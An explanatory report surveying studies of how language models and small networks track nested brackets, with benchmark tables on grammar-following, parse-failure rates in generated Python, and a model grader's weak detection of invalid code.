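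The test strings opened one or more brackets and then repeated short pairs many times, as in `[()()()`, so the network had to remember the first opener. The network's accuracy stayed at about 80% up to 100,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the same short strings, fell to about 50% at 20,480 tokens, which is chance on this test. Three models from late 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Thinking, received a description of the stack algorithm but no tools. Their accuracy fell quickly with length, and testing stopped at around 1,000 tokens because their reasoning used up the output allowance. A coding assistant that can run a parser avoids the problem.

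The depth test used short strings nested up to ten deep. Takashiro and colleagues froze the network and trained new linear probes on these strings to read the type of each open bracket. They found the network's state substantially more robust than those of the other sequence models. This shows that the state still contained the deeper part of the stack, but not that the network would predict the right closers at depths 6 to 10. Unlike the network, the probes had been trained on strings up to depth 10.

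The closest test for large general-purpose models is in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026). They put the grammar of an invented robot-control language in the prompt, replaced its keywords with meaningless tokens, and asked the models to write programs that followed an instruction. Loops and conditions could nest up to ten deep.

| Model | Programs with valid syntax | Programs with the intended structure |
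|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |

For Mimo-V2-flash, another large model, raising the depth limit from 2 to 20 reduced valid syntax from 42% to 10% and correct structure from 39% to 0.5%. Among programs that parsed, the share with the correct structure fell from nearly all to about one in twenty. Deeper programs are also longer, and this experiment doesn't separate the effects of depth and length, which the Boolean experiment tried to do. Depth is also not the only difficulty, since more than half the programs failed to parse even at a limit of 2. Restoring familiar keywords at depth 10 raised valid syntax only slightly, from 21.5% to 24.5%.

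### What this means for generated code

Capable models rarely make bracket errors on short programs in familiar languages. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, found that only 0.4% of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 421 standard Python problems failed to parse. Most of these problems need only a short function, so this figure doesn't measure the error rate for deep nesting.

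When Fetanat reran two further-trained versions of the model on other hardware, between 63% and 67% of their answers failed to parse, up from 0.42% in an earlier run. For one version, 98.6% of the failures involved a closing bracket with no opener or with an opener of the wrong type, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. Only one of its 36,051 invalid answers looked like code that stopped too early. Choosing a token with one bracket too many would produce errors like this, but the cause is unknown and may be a fault in how the software loaded the models.

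The same experiment tested how well a model notices bracket errors in code it reads. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct graded the answers without running them. It approved 60.6% of the invalid answers from one damaged version, compared with 83.4% of the valid ones. Whatever that model represents about depth, it often failed to reject code with an impossible bracket. A parser catches every such error with very little compute, so a model's approval is a poor substitute for parsing.

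Code that parses can still be wrong. With 128 attempts per problem, that damaged version produced at least one answer that parsed and was approved by the grader for 66.5% of problems, but produced one that passed the tests for only 28.3%. Some of the gap came from problems that didn't include the function name used in the tests.

*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) reports that programming failures were only weakly associated with the complexity of the solution on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, LiveCodeBench, models failed more often on more complex problems. One problem that every model failed asked whether a string of square brackets contained a valid nested part. The models misunderstood the task and solved the more familiar problem of checking whether the brackets were balanced.

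Someone reviewing generated code can therefore reasonably rely on a parser to check brackets and focus more on whether the nesting is what was intended, especially in an unfamiliar format. The more specific warnings are based on small models. A bracket in a comment caused an error in a sparse research model, many closed brackets on a line caused one in a model with 7 billion parameters, and accuracy fell beyond depth 5 in networks with four to eight layers trained on only one task.

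None of these studies reports bracket errors by depth for the strongest current models on ordinary code. This would be simple to measure, because a parser can find the true depth at every point in a file. One could cut real files at points of known depth, ask a model to complete each one, and record how often the result fails to parse at each depth, with and without stray brackets in nearby strings.
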